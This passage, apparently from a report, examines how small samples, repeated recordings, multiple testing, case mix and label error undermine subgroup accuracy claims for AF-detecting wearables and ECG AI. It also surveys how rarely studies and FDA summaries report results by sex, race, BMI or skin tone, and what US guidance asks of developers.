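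The comparison with pale skin also becomes weaker. The gap of 18 points is 3.1 standard errors if every recording is independent. With about ten recordings per person in both groups, it is only 1.9 standard errors if ρ is 0.2 and 1.3 if ρ is 0.5. Whether the gap is statistically significant therefore depends on ρ, which the paper does not give. The gap may well be real, because it fits the optics, but its size is very uncertain.

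The trial's design partly explains this difficulty. Sollee and colleagues calculated that they needed 114 usable recordings to show that overall accuracy exceeded 93.8%, and raised the target to 250 participants to allow for subgroup analyses. They aimed for half of the participants to be in AF, but only a quarter were. If half of the 32 people with dark skin had been in AF, sensitivity for that group would have been calculated from 16 people.

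Repeated recordings matter even more in the intensive-care benchmark, where each patient with AF supplied an average of 528 AF segments. One patient's segments together give no more information than 1/ρ independent segments, however many there are. If the test set included six Asian patients with AF, they would have supplied about 3,200 AF segments at that average, but with a ρ of 0.5 these would give only as much information as about 12 independent segments.

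### An AUROC that may come from one patient

Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart and can be fatal. Moulaeifard and colleagues reported an AUROC for detecting it of 0.84 in White patients and 0.39 in Black patients. The second figure is worse than chance, so a reader of the table could conclude that the network fails dangerously in Black patients.

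Only 53 patients in the dataset had ventricular tachycardia. The researchers tested the network on two of ten folds, so about 11 of these patients were probably in the test set. Black patients make up 9.2% of the dataset, which suggests that about one of the 11 was Black.

A simple model shows how much chance could change an AUROC calculated from one patient with ventricular tachycardia. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.75 in every ethnic group, the figure for the whole test set. Suppose scores for segments with and without the rhythm follow bell curves of equal width, and all of a patient's segments get about the same score. The AUROC from one such patient would fall between 0.16 and 1.00 in 95% of cases, and would be 0.39 or lower in about 11%. If the Black, Asian and Hispanic figures each came from one such patient, there would be nearly a 30% chance that at least one was that low.

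The label may also be wrong. In one database on PhysioNet, an archive of medical recordings, the ventricular tachycardia labels came from rhythms that staff had charted at the bedside. The benchmark's labels come from similar notes, and each note can label up to 30 segments. Patients with ventricular tachycardia had an average of 24 segments each, so the Black patients' result could depend on a single note. Because ventricular tachycardia often lasts only seconds, most of the segments labelled by that note might show another rhythm.

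Results for other rare rhythms are just as erratic. Junctional rhythm, which starts near the boundary between the heart's upper and lower chambers, had an AUROC of 0.18 in patients with normal BMI and 0.82 in those with obesity. Only 78 patients in the dataset had it, so about 16 were probably in the test set. Moulaeifard and colleagues say they kept the smallest classes to encourage better methods, and acknowledge that small samples may contribute to the variation. Both points are reasonable, but without patient counts beside the figures, readers can easily mistake a result from one patient for a result that applies to the whole group.

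### Some gaps appear by chance in a large table

The benchmark reports AUROCs for 17 rhythm outputs in 17 groups defined by sex, BMI, ethnicity, blood pressure and heart rate. Of the 289 resulting cells, 23 are blank because there were too few samples. If the network worked equally well in every group, and a valid test compared each of the other 266 AUROCs with the AUROC in the remaining patients, about 13 differences would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

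The subgroup results are averages, and they overlap because the same patients appear under sex, BMI and ethnicity, and some rhythms appear in more than one task. One unusual patient could therefore produce several striking results. Without confidence intervals, readers cannot tell which gaps are larger than chance would produce.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 266 tests, a gap would have to exceed about 3.7 standard errors instead of 1.96. Distinguishing sensitivities of 95% and 90% with the same power would then take about 1,150 cases per group instead of 430.

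The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. For each test, researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the groups were equal. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 5% × 1/266, the next with 5% × 2/266, and so on. They accept every result up to the last one that falls below its limit. The aim is to keep the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5% or less.

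Choosing a few comparisons in advance has a smaller drawback than either correction. In the FibriCheck trial, Sollee and colleagues set a recruitment target for people with darker skin because they expected weaker signals from them. That makes the skin-tone gap more credible than the 7.5-point gap between people with and without a previous stroke, which no one had predicted from optics. But planning comparisons in advance does not make up for the small number of people.

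### No significant difference does not mean equal

Suppose a device detects 45 of 50 AF cases in each of two groups. The measured gap is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +12 percentage points. The result is consistent with equal sensitivity and with a gap of 10 points in either direction. Small studies that find "no significant difference" often have too few cases to measure the difference precisely.

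In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested two published models designed to detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, in ultrasound scans. Their dataset had 599 labelled scans, including 505 from White patients, 43 from Asian patients, 27 from Black patients and 17 from Latino patients. They used the dataset's three predefined test sets, each of which contained only four or five scans from Black patients.

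| Group | AUROC of the first model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.95 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Black | 0.52 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Asian | 0.87 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Latino | 0.61 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Women | 0.98 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Men | 0.93 | 0.80–0.99 |

An interval from 0.00 to 1.00 covers every possible AUROC. In Black patients, the AUROCs on the three test sets were 0.50, 1.00 and 0.50. The gap between the sexes also varied between test sets. In three-way severity grading, the first model was 89.4% accurate in women and 60.1% in men on one test set, but 71.3% in women and 75.6% in men on another.

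Feeney and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by sex or race, even before correcting for multiple tests. They concluded that there was too little evidence that the models are valid for these groups, so the models may be equally accurate across them or may fail seriously in some.

To show that a model is similarly accurate in two groups, researchers need to set an equivalence margin, the largest gap they would accept, before seeing the data. They then calculate a confidence interval for the gap, usually a 90% interval, which corresponds to testing each side of the margin at the 5% level. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the study supports equivalence.

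With a margin of 5 percentage points, the 50-case study above would fail, because its 90% interval runs from about −10 to +10 points. If both groups truly have a sensitivity of 90%, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of success is:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 617

At 5% prevalence, finding the roughly 615 cases of atrial fibrillation (AF) needed in each group means screening about 12,300 people per group. Widening the margin, which is the largest acceptable difference in sensitivity between groups, to 10 points reduces the number needed to about 155 cases. But developers would then have to accept up to 100 more missed cases per 1,000 people with AF in one group, so choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm. In a very large study, a 2-point gap can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin.

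An FDA document on software that estimates atrial fibrillation (AF) burden, the share of time someone spends in AF, shows how hard it is to test accuracy limits in small groups. The developers set a limit of 15 percentage points for the upper end of the range expected to contain about 95% of the software's errors. In people who had undergone ablation, a procedure that scars heart tissue to prevent AF, the upper end was 15.4 points, so the software missed its target. But that figure came from 36 measurements, and its confidence interval ran from 11.1 to 19.1 points, so the true value could be well below or well above the limit.

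The same document describes accuracy as "similar across subgroups" for sex, race, ethnicity, age and skin tone. Judging this claim requires a confidence interval for each group's accuracy and a margin within which accuracies count as similar.

### A precise gap can still mislead

A confidence interval reflects chance variation in the sample. It does not show whether the groups had comparable patients or equally accurate labels, and a larger sample does not correct for differences in either.

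Groups often differ in case mix, the proportion of easy and difficult cases. Among patients with aortic stenosis in the ultrasound dataset, 67% of White patients had the significant form, compared with 39% of Asian patients. If severe disease is easier to detect, a model will probably miss a larger share of the Asian cases, even if it is equally accurate for both groups at each level of severity.

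Pfohl and colleagues show that case mix can produce gaps even when a model predicts as well as the data allow. In an invented example, groups E and F have 1,000 people each. In both groups, 80% of people with clear ECG signs and 20% of people with subtle signs have a disease. A model correctly gives these probabilities and flags anyone above 50%.

| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| People with clear signs | 200 | 400 |
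| People with subtle signs | 800 | 600 |
| Cases with clear signs | 160 | 320 |
| Cases with subtle signs | 160 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 73% |
| Specificity | 94% | 86% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but its sensitivity differs by 23 percentage points. A test that better separates the subtle cases would help group E, but lowering the group's threshold would not, because the next possible threshold flags everyone.

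The weighted comparison that Pfohl and colleagues recommend can identify this kind of gap. If analysts weighted everyone to match group E's mix of 20% clear and 80% subtle signs, sensitivity would be 50%, the same as in group E, so the mix of signs explains the whole gap.

This method can also hide a real problem. Suppose a harmless ECG feature is common in group F and rare in the training data, and the model misclassifies it as disease. The model would make the same error in the few people in group E who have the feature. Weighting by that feature would make the gap disappear, even though far more people in group F would still get false alarms. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a weighted comparison cannot always distinguish a poorly trained model from an unavoidable difference between groups, so analysts should report the unweighted gap too.

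Prevalence, the share of people who have a condition, affects some accuracy measures more than others. Zhou and colleagues report almost the same AUROC in outpatients (0.805) and inpatients (0.800), which means the model ranked patients about equally well in both settings. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how many flags are correct as the threshold changes, was lower in outpatients (0.671) than in inpatients (0.828), probably because heart disease was less common in outpatients.

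Errors in the reference labels have a similar effect. Suppose a share q of the recordings labelled as AF really show AF. If the device's errors are unrelated to the labelling errors, then:

measured sensitivity = q × true sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a device has a true sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% in two groups. If 5% of the people labelled as having AF in one group do not have it, the device's measured sensitivity in that group is 90.4%. If the other group's labels are all correct, the device appears nearly 5 points better there, although it works equally well in both. Testing more people would measure this false gap more precisely but would not remove it.

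Even careful human readers disagree. *Cardiologent* (2026) uses a database of ECGs recorded during surgery on 482 patients, in which at least two of five anaesthetists read each recording. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.930:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.930 means the readers agreed 96.5% of the time, if chance alone would produce 50% agreement. The remaining disagreements can distort subgroup comparisons if difficult rhythms are more common in one group or if one group's recordings are noisier.

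Choosing a separate threshold for each group can hide gaps in accuracy between groups, and in small groups these thresholds are unreliable. With nine AF cases, a threshold that detects at least 80% must detect eight, so the eighth-highest score among those cases sets the threshold. One person's recording then determines the specificity for the whole group, and the same threshold could perform quite differently on new patients. Researchers can avoid this by setting the threshold on separate data.

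### Remedies and their costs

The easiest improvement is to resample patients instead of recordings, a method called the cluster bootstrap. Analysts draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many patients as the original set. They include all of each patient's recordings, calculate the accuracy, and repeat the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Anyone with access to the benchmark's data could do this without recruiting new patients.

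Resampling patients is unreliable when there are only a few of them. Suppose five people made ten recordings each, and the software misread every recording from one person and none from the others. About a third of the resamples would omit that person and give a sensitivity of 100%, and the interval would run from 40% to 100%. If the software had instead misread two recordings from each person, every resample would give 80%, and the interval would have zero width. Five people are too few to show how much accuracy varies from person to person, whatever calculation is used.

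Partial pooling makes better use of existing data by borrowing information from other groups. A simple version combines a group's own result with the overall result:

estimate = w × group result + (1 − w) × overall result

The weight w on the group's own result is τ² / (τ² + s²), where τ is how much true sensitivity typically varies between groups and s is the standard error of that result. Suppose the software detects 95% of cases overall but only 7 of 10 in one group. If τ is 5 percentage points and s is 14.5, w is about 0.11 and the estimated sensitivity for the group is 92.3%. If the software instead detected 350 of 500 cases in the group, s would be only about 2 points and the estimate would be about 74%.

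Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) note in *Model-based metrics* that in a study of a few thousand people representative of the US population, only about 1.3% would be Black men aged 39 to 52. Data from people of the same race but a different age, or the same age but a different race, may be informative about that group. The researchers therefore model how a classifier's scores vary with true diagnosis, group and other traits. They fit this model to data from everyone and use it to estimate measures such as AUROC for each group.

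They tested the method on simulated heart-risk data and hospital-readmission records, where a much larger dataset provided close approximations of the true values for comparison. Its estimates for small groups were more accurate and stable than estimates based only on each group's own data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) used another form of partial pooling and obtained narrower confidence intervals that still contained the true value about as often as they should.

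Pooling biases estimates towards the average. In the extreme case described by *SureMap* (2024), analysts give every group the overall result, which varies little from sample to sample but is wrong for any group that differs. In educational test data, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that heavy pooling increased the error when the group that supplied the information differed from the small group. The worst cases included Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, who averaged about two per state.

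That is a serious drawback when the purpose is to find groups for whom a device fails. In the example above, the pooled estimate of 92.3% would be far too high if the device detected only 70% of cases in that group. Miller and colleagues advise checking the pooled model against data it has not seen, and returning to the group's own data if the pooled model fits worse. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) develops a way to choose how much to pool without setting aside a validation sample. Reporting the raw counts beside the pooled estimate would let readers see how much of it comes from other groups.

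Researchers can also combine the results of several studies. But a trial like FibriCheck's includes only about five people with dark skin and AF, so it would take more than 80 such trials to reach 430. The trials would also differ in their devices, thresholds, software versions and skin-tone measures, so a combined figure might not describe any product on sale. Published subgroup results may overstate gaps if researchers are more likely to report large ones. Sharing individual patients' data would reduce that problem.

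The most direct solution is to deliberately recruit more people from the smallest groups than their share of the population. Feeney and colleagues call for this because randomly sampling a hospital's patients would add few people from those groups. Recruiting people already known to have AF would also avoid screening 8,600 people to find 430 cases. The recruitment target has to apply to people in AF within each group, unlike the skin-tone target in the FibriCheck trial.

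Repeated recordings can reduce the number of people needed. With ten recordings per person and a ρ of 0.5, each person provides as much information as about 1.8 independent recordings, so about 240 people per group would give the same precision as 430 single recordings. But a sample with equal numbers from each group doesn't match the population, so researchers must weight the groups by their shares of the population before reporting an overall figure.

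## How often studies and manufacturers report results by group

Researchers can combine small studies only if those studies publish results by group, and few do. Of 130 clinical studies of AF detection from PPG, two gave results by race and none by skin tone. In the public summaries of 691 AI devices authorised in the United States, 7% of manufacturers gave accuracy by sex and 2.5% by race or ethnicity. Manufacturers may have told the regulator more than they published, so these figures may understate how much testing by group took place.

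In surveys, "reporting" can mean either stating how many women or people with dark skin took part in a study or giving the accuracy for each group. Stating who took part is much more common, but it does not show whether a device works equally well for everyone.

### Studies of AF detection

Li and colleagues mapped the research on PPG and cardiovascular disease in a 2026 conference abstract in the journal *Circulation*. They searched six databases for English-language work on adults from January 2015 to May 2024, screened 4,981 articles and included 635. They checked how many of those discussed problems related to skin pigmentation.

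| Problem discussed | All 635 articles | 130 clinical studies of AF detection |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limits, such as melanin absorbing light | 68 | 11 |
| Weaknesses of skin-tone measures such as the Fitzpatrick scale | 4 | 0 |
| Too few participants with darker skin | 40 | 11 |

The two AF studies that reported separate results, the Fitbit Heart Study and the 111-person trial of a wrist device, split them by race rather than skin tone. The Fitbit study reported screening yields, not accuracy, so the wrist-device trial was the only one of the 130 studies to give accuracy by race. Its result for Black participants may come from four people or fewer.

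The review did not count results by sex or BMI, which the Fitbit researchers also published. It ended before the FibriCheck trial appeared in 2025. It included conference abstracts, which rarely have room for a table of results by group, so some researchers may have done these analyses without reporting them in the abstract.

Fewer than a third of publications on ECG-based AI reported patients' ethnicity, according to a finding cited in *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Disease Diagnosis*.

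*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* covers 545 validation studies of radiology AI products. Researchers gave the number of patients by age, sex or race in 392 of the studies, but reported accuracy for any of these groups in only 83. Six of those 83 left out the number of patients in each group, so readers cannot judge how precise their results are.

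### Who takes part in tests of wearables

*The Representation of Different Populations* (Schipper, 2026) reviewed 186 studies that compared wearables with a reference device. Most tested pulse rate, and the others tested blood oxygen, heart rate variability, blood pressure or breathing rate. The review did not cover AF detection, but AF detectors in watches use the same kind of sensor.

| Trait | Studies that reported it |
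|---|---|
| Sex | 179 (96%) |
| Age | 178 (96%) |
| BMI | 101 (54%) |
| Fitzpatrick skin type | 35 (19%) |

Only 15 studies reported all of these traits as well as height and weight. The share of studies reporting skin type rose from 1 of 24 in 2019 to 5 of 13 in the first half of 2025, although these numbers are small.

The participants differed from typical wearable users. On average, 43% of a study's participants were women, compared with 71% in the Fitbit Heart Study. About 14% had a BMI of 30 or above, compared with 38% in the Fitbit study. At least half of the studies had no participants over 65. At least half also had none with obesity, and the same was true for each of the two darkest skin types.

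Older people made up 20% of participants, but 97% of these older people were in studies of patients, as were 77% of people with obesity. The studies therefore provide little evidence about healthy older people, who might buy a watch to check for AF. Researchers in 31 studies accepted only younger adults, probably because many tests involved hard exercise. No study excluded people by skin tone, so the shortage of participants with dark skin must have come from recruitment or other barriers to taking part.

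Whether a group counts as under-represented depends on the benchmark. Schipper used equal shares as the benchmark, such as 25% in each of four BMI classes, because equal groups are best for comparing accuracy. By that standard, underweight people were under-represented because they made up only 7% of participants. But only 1.6% of the general population is underweight, so a sample that matched the population would have included fewer.

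Few studies gave the number of people in each class, so Schipper estimated most of these shares from the average and standard deviation, assuming a bell curve. With the pooled average BMI of 24.8 and standard deviation of 4.2, such a curve puts about 11% of people at 30 or above and 7% below 18.5. Real BMI values usually have a shorter lower tail than a bell curve, so the underweight share is probably too high. Schipper also rounded any share smaller than one participant down to zero. The skin-type figures come from only 19 studies with 876 participants, and researchers who measure skin type may try harder to recruit people with dark skin.

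These studies would be too small to be useful for comparing groups even with better reporting. Their median size was 30 participants. At that size, a study in which 9% of participants had skin type V, a higher share than in most, would include about three people with that skin type.

### Audits of devices authorised in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence when it authorises a device. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

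*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* is the audit that comes closest to measuring accuracy reporting. It covers 691 devices authorised by July 2023. Manufacturers gave results for at least one kind of group in 60 summaries (8.7%). They split results by sex in 49, by age in 37, by race or ethnicity in 17, by BMI in five and by skin tone in one.

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024. They found that 43.5% of summaries reported participants' sex and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. An earlier review found race or ethnicity in only 3.6% of summaries from 1995 to 2023, so reporting seems to have improved. These figures count summaries that described who took part, whether or not they also reported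 the device's accuracy for each group.

Audits that count only clinical studies give higher percentages. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers 903 devices, of which 55.9% had a clinical performance study, according to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals. Of those studies, 145 (28.7%) had information on sex subgroups and 117 (23.2%) had information on age subgroups. As a share of all 903 devices, the figure for sex is 16%.

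According to epocrates, the MIT Critical Data research group searched for registered prospective trials of AI devices listed by December 2025 and found 34, covering about 2.5% of the devices. About nine of the trials had any subgroup analysis, and three reported race or ethnicity.

These percentages combine all medical specialties, and about three-quarters of the devices in the 691-device and 168-device audits were for radiology. Only 11 of the 168 devices from 2024 were cardiovascular. If the manufacturers of those 11 reported race as often as the others did, about two of the 11 summaries would include it.

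The number of heart devices also depends on how auditors count them. The FDA assigns each device to a specialty panel, and the cardiovascular panel's share was between 6.5% and 10.1% in these audits. Hussain, Guni and colleagues counted by use instead in *Is the FDA regulation of cardiology AI devices supporting cardiovascular innovation* and found cardiology applications in 277 of 1,016 devices (27.3%), most of them for imaging. High-quality trials supported only 3.2% of devices, but the abstract gives no figures on sex or race.

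### What four public documents disclose

Four FDA documents on heart products give no accuracy figures by sex, race, BMI or skin tone.

| Product | People in the main analysis | Group information |
|---|---|---|
| Apple rhythm notifications (2018) | 226 | Participants' average age and sex; a statement on skin tone |
| Samsung rhythm notifications (2023) | 810 | None |
| Apple AFib History | 280 | A statement that accuracy was similar by sex, race, ethnicity, age and skin tone |
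| Anumana low-ejection-fraction software (2025 update) | No new clinical test | None |

Apple's statement on skin tone refers to a bench test with 1.3 million measurements from 1,124 people, according to Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, which reproduces the FDA's text. The text does not give the number of people with each skin type or any confidence intervals. It lists dark tattoos, but not dark skin, among the things that can interfere with the sensor.

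The clinical study of Apple's notifications enrolled 269 people, of whom 210 were men. That is 78.1%, but the document gives 80.2%, which would match a total of 262. While wearing an ECG patch, 57 participants received a notification, and 78.9% of those notifications were correct. If a fifth of the 57 were women, the figure for women would be based on about 12 people. If nine of 12 notifications were correct, the exact 95% confidence interval would be 43% to 95%.

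The FDA document for Samsung's feature reports a sensitivity of 68.0% (interval 60.5–75.5%) and a specificity of 98.8%. It does not report participants' sex, race, BMI or skin tone. Samsung ran bench tests on "potential confounder conditions", which may have included skin tone, but the document does not list the conditions.

The sensitivity interval implies that about 150 of Samsung's 810 participants had AF. A group that made up a tenth of them would have about 15 cases. If the watch detected 10 of the 15, the interval for its sensitivity in that group would run from 38% to 88%. This range is too wide to show whether the watch works well for the group, but other researchers could combine the counts with those from similar trials.

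Apple's AFib History feature estimates AF burden. FDA's *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* describes the feature's subgroup analyses as "non-powered", meaning that Apple did not recruit enough people to detect differences reliably. It gives error figures and intervals for people with different amounts of AF, including one category with only six measurements, but none by sex, race or skin tone. Small numbers alone therefore do not explain the omission.

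The FDA's (2025) public summary for an update to Anumana's low-ejection-fraction software contained no clinical accuracy figures, because the clearance relied on equivalence to the previous version. The FDA also approved a plan that lets Anumana make certain future changes without a new application. Under the plan, each new version must have sensitivity and specificity at least as high as the last, and at least one must improve.

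The published criteria for these changes do not mention groups. If one group supplied 5% of the cases, sensitivity for that group could fall by 10 percentage points while everyone else's rose by 1 point, and overall sensitivity would still rise by 0.45 points. Innolitics reports that Apple's plan for updating its rhythm notifications does set minimum requirements for the age, sex, race and skin tone of people in future tests, although the published description gives no numbers.

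### Statements without figures for ECG software

The evidence for the previous version of Anumana's algorithm came from 16,000 ECGs at four American health systems, according to Innolitics' *Low Ejection Fraction AI-ECG Algorithm*. The overall sensitivity and specificity it reports match those in the four-hospital study by Carter and colleagues. Both report no significant differences by sex or race, but Innolitics adds that performance varied by BMI.

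Innolitics reports that an ECG model of heart disease had worse results in some BMI groups. This is a rare sign that BMI affects such a model, as the physiology would suggest, but Innolitics does not say which groups had worse results or how large the differences were. Its summaries also need checking against the originals, since its account of Apple's hypertension feature did not match Apple's own.

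Bunkerhill ECG-EF, a competing product, was tested similarly on 15,994 patient records. Its accuracy varied by age and medical history, but not significantly by sex or race, according to Innolitics' *Bunkerhill ECG-EF*. The overall accuracy figures imply that about 1,700 of these patients had a low ejection fraction. A group that made up a tenth of those 1,700 would have about 170 cases, enough to measure sensitivity to within about 6 percentage points. Publishing results by group would therefore be useful for a test this large.

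### Why a figure may be missing

The document on AFib History shows that a manufacturer can analyse results by race and skin tone without the figures becoming public. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes the MIT group making the same point about its own survey, that the absence of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". A missing figure could also mean that nobody did the analysis, and readers of a summary usually cannot tell which.

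Other figures appear outside the summaries, and 39.4% of the 691 audited devices had at least one related peer-reviewed publication. But articles and abstracts can be just as vague. In *Translating Deep Learning to Clinical Practice*, Hakim, Lee and colleagues report "consistent results across demographic subgroups" for a cleared ECG model, but the abstract doesn't give those results.

Reporting rates also depend on how auditors define demographic information. The audit of 691 devices found none in 95.5% of summaries, while a review of 692 devices from the same period found none in 77.9%, according to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*. The first audit seems to have counted a summary only if it gave participants' race or ethnicity, since it sorts the remaining 4.5% by their share of minority participants. The second review found a similar rate of reporting on race and ethnicity, at 3.6%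 of summaries. Similarly, Almarie and colleagues state in their abstract that 15.5% of summaries provided demographic data, although 45.8% gave participants' sex, race or ethnicity.

The results that become public may not be typical, because journals and researchers may favour striking gaps. Suppose 100 teams each test a device that works equally well in two groups. About five will find a statistically significant gap by chance. If all five publish but only ten of the other 95 do, a third of the published comparisons will show a gap that does not exist.

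Manufacturers have the opposite incentive, to report no difference between groups. If 100 manufacturers each tested a device that detects 95% of AF cases in one group and 90% in another, using 50 cases per group, about 84 could truthfully report no statistically significant difference.

Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which 9 of 11 studies of cardiovascular AI found significant differences between racial groups, while Anumana and Bunkerhill found none. These studies tested different models in different patients, so their results could differ even without selective publication. But nobody can estimate the typical difference between groups from them without knowing how many other comparisons remain unpublished.

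## What regulators and clinical bodies ask developers to report

Regulators and research bodies often ask developers to report accuracy by sex, age, race and ethnicity, but most of their documents are recommendations. The most relevant one for heart-rhythm software, a US guidance on AI devices, was still a draft in October 2026. None of the documents sets a minimum number of AF cases for each group or specifically lists BMI or blood pressure as a trait by which developers should report accuracy.

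### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA published its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The final version was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. The FDA therefore aims to publish it by autumn 2027.

Even the final version of the FDA's guidance will not bind developers, who may use another approach that satisfies the law. But FDA reviewers can request more information before they authorise a device, so ignoring the recommendations could slow an application.

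The draft recommends that developers write a plan for subgroup analysis before the test. The plan should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital site, recording equipment and other factors that may affect performance. Height and weight appear in a separate list of patient characteristics that developers should describe. A developer could therefore include BMI or blood pressure in the plan as a relevant factor, or leave both out.

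Several of the FDA's statistical recommendations address weaknesses in the studies of heart-rhythm software:

- **Confidence intervals.** Developers should give one for every accuracy figure. If a patient supplies several recordings, the calculation should allow for their similarity. The FibriCheck trial's interval for dark skin did not.
- **Rejected recordings.** Developers should report how many recordings the software rejects as poor quality, then recalculate accuracy as if it had misclassified all of them. Carter and colleagues did this for their ECG model overall, but not by race.
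- **Thresholds.** If users can choose between several decision thresholds, developers should report subgroup results for each one.
- **Missing traits.** If a dataset lacks demographic information, developers should explain why, and how they have controlled the resulting risk.

The draft is less demanding about sample size. Developers need enough people to test a subgroup difference reliably only if they make a specific claim about that subgroup's performance. Otherwise, they should include "reasonable numbers of patients", a phrase the draft does not define. A developer who makes no claim about people with dark skin can therefore test fewer of them. Apple's AFib History document reports "non-powered" subgroup analyses and states that accuracy was similar across groups. The FDA could treat such statements as performance claims, so that developers would need enough people in each subgroup to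 test them reliably.

### The draft's ECG example with its intervals filled in

The FDA wrote a sample public summary for developers, describing a fictional ECG model that detects "Disease X". The fictional test includes 25,000 patients from five health systems, and 20% of them have the disease. The summary gives sensitivity by race but has placeholders instead of confidence intervals. The table includes intervals calculated with the Wilson formula, assuming that the disease is equally common in every group.

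| Group | Patients with Disease X | Sensitivity | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,775 | 85.3% | 84–86% |
| Black | 680 | 82.9% | 80–86% |
| Asian | 315 | 83.9% | 79–88% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 65 | 81.6% | 71–89% |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 15 | 83.6% | 59–95% |

The fictional study counts as a success if the lower end of the interval for overall sensitivity is at least 75%. If the same rule applied to each group, the model would fail in the last two, although their measured sensitivities are close to everyone else's. The study would need about 166 American Indian and Alaska Native patients with the disease for that group to pass at the same sensitivity, roughly two and a half times as many as in the example. Such a rule would give developers a reason to recruit more people from small groups.

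The example also has tables by age, ECG machine and hospital, but none by sex or BMI. It gives each group's sensitivity and positive predictive value but not specificity, so readers cannot compare false-alarm rates without knowing the disease's prevalence in each group.

The fictional study excludes patients whose records are missing race or age. That makes the tables complete, but it could distort them if this information is missing more often at some hospitals or in some groups.

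### Guidance on sex, age, race and ethnicity

Two older FDA documents cover medical devices in general. FDA's *Evaluation of Sex-Specific Data in Medical Device Clinical Studies* (2025) recommends ways to enrol both sexes and to analyse and report their results. It is final, but such documents do not have the force of law, according to the government's notice on them.

The current version of the FDA's guidance on sex-specific data dates from 31 March 2025. The agency reissued the decade-old guidance after removing material related to diversity, equity and inclusion (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA reissues sex-specific data guidance after sanitizing anything considered DEI-related*). It did not adopt a modernised version it had proposed in the last weeks of the Biden administration.

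An executive order by President Trump also led the FDA to remove its draft guidance on diversity action plans, which set out how companies will recruit a varied group of participants. A 2022 law required these plans for certain device studies, but the requirement was to take effect only after the FDA issued final guidance. The AI draft still mentions the plans and lists race and ethnicity among its subgroups, though those passages could change before the final version.

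The FDA's final guidance *Evaluation and Reporting of Age-, Race-, and Ethnicity-Specific Data* (2017) extends the advice on sex to age, race and ethnicity. It applies to any device whose application includes clinical data. It also encourages developers to consider related characteristics, such as body size, if they expect a device's safety or effectiveness to vary between groups, but it doesn't mention BMI specifically.

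When developers expect clinically relevant differences between groups, the 2017 guidance advises them to enrol enough people from each group for a meaningful analysis and to limit the risk of false findings from testing several groups. This advice seems to apply to optical AF detectors, because melanin weakens their signal. But the guidance covers race and ethnicity, which are poor stand-ins for skin tone. A developer could enrol many Black participants and still have few with very dark skin.

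### Pulse oximeters as a precedent for skin-tone testing

The FDA has more experience with skin tone in pulse oximeters, which can overestimate oxygen levels in people with dark skin. In 2013 it recommended that manufacturers include people with dark skin in their tests. Sleep Review reports that Johns Hopkins researchers later searched clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. They found at least one term in 4.1% of summaries from before the guidance and in 25% of those since 2016.

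A manufacturer could have run the recommended test without mentioning it in the summary, so the study measured public disclosure more directly than testing. Three-quarters of the later summaries still had no information for buyers on the subject. This is good evidence that voluntary guidance improves disclosure but leaves large gaps.

FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a draft that would replace the 2013 recommendations on testing. It proposes testing at least 150 participants instead of at least ten, and classifying their skin on the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale. Taylor reports that finalising the draft is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. It may therefore take longer than the AI guidance.

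Testing an AF detector would take more participants than these numbers provide for, because the detector is either right or wrong about each person, whereas an oximeter test measures the size of each reading's error. If a quarter of 150 participants had dark skin, that group would have about 38 people. Even if all 38 had AF and the detector found 34 of them, the interval for its sensitivity would be 76–96%.

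The oximeter draft also excludes general wellness products, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. A company can sell a watch's oxygen reading as a wellness feature without FDA review. Apple, Samsung and Fitbit sought clearance for their AF detectors, so a similar exclusion would not have covered those features.

### The US non-discrimination rule

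A separate federal rule, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal health funding. They may not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI and paper-based risk scores. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

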